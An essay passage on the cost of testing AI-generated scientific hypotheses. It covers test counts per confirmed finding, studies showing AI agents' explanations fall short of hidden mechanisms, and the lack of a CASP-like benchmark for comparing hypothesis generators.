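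Raising the share of true hypotheses saves the most tests when most hypotheses are false. Going from 1% true to 10% cuts the number of tests per confirmed finding from 165 to 18, and going to 30% cuts it to about 7. Further increases save fewer tests. Even if every hypothesis were true, the laboratory would need about three tests per confirmed finding, because each finding has to pass twice and some true ones fail.

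So the optimists are right about the arithmetic, but there is little evidence yet that AI hypotheses are true more often than human ones. Stanford University's AI institute wrote in its *AI Index Report 2026* that the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries "remains short". In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents data generated by hidden mechanisms based on published papers, and asked for explanations. They then tested whether each explanation led to correct predictions for conditions the agent had not seen, which is a better test than expert opinion. The agents' explanations fell well short of the hidden mechanisms.

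AI systems also rarely suggest that an expected effect is absent. Bao and colleagues found such hypotheses in 0.8% of the human papers, and every model proposed them even less often. If tests supported such a hypothesis, other laboratories could stop looking for the effect and test something else.

Protein structure prediction shows that better predictions can replace experiments, but biologists could use CASP's blind tests to judge how far to trust the predictions. Hypothesis generators have no comparable record, and building one would take many laboratory tests. If one system's hypotheses were true 30% of the time and another's 10%, a laboratory would need to test about 110 from each to have an 80% chance of telling the two systems apart. At 50 tests a month, that would take more than four months.

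To check a ranking, a laboratory also has to test some hypotheses near the bottom of the list. If it tests only the top ones, it can't find out how many true hypotheses are ranked low.
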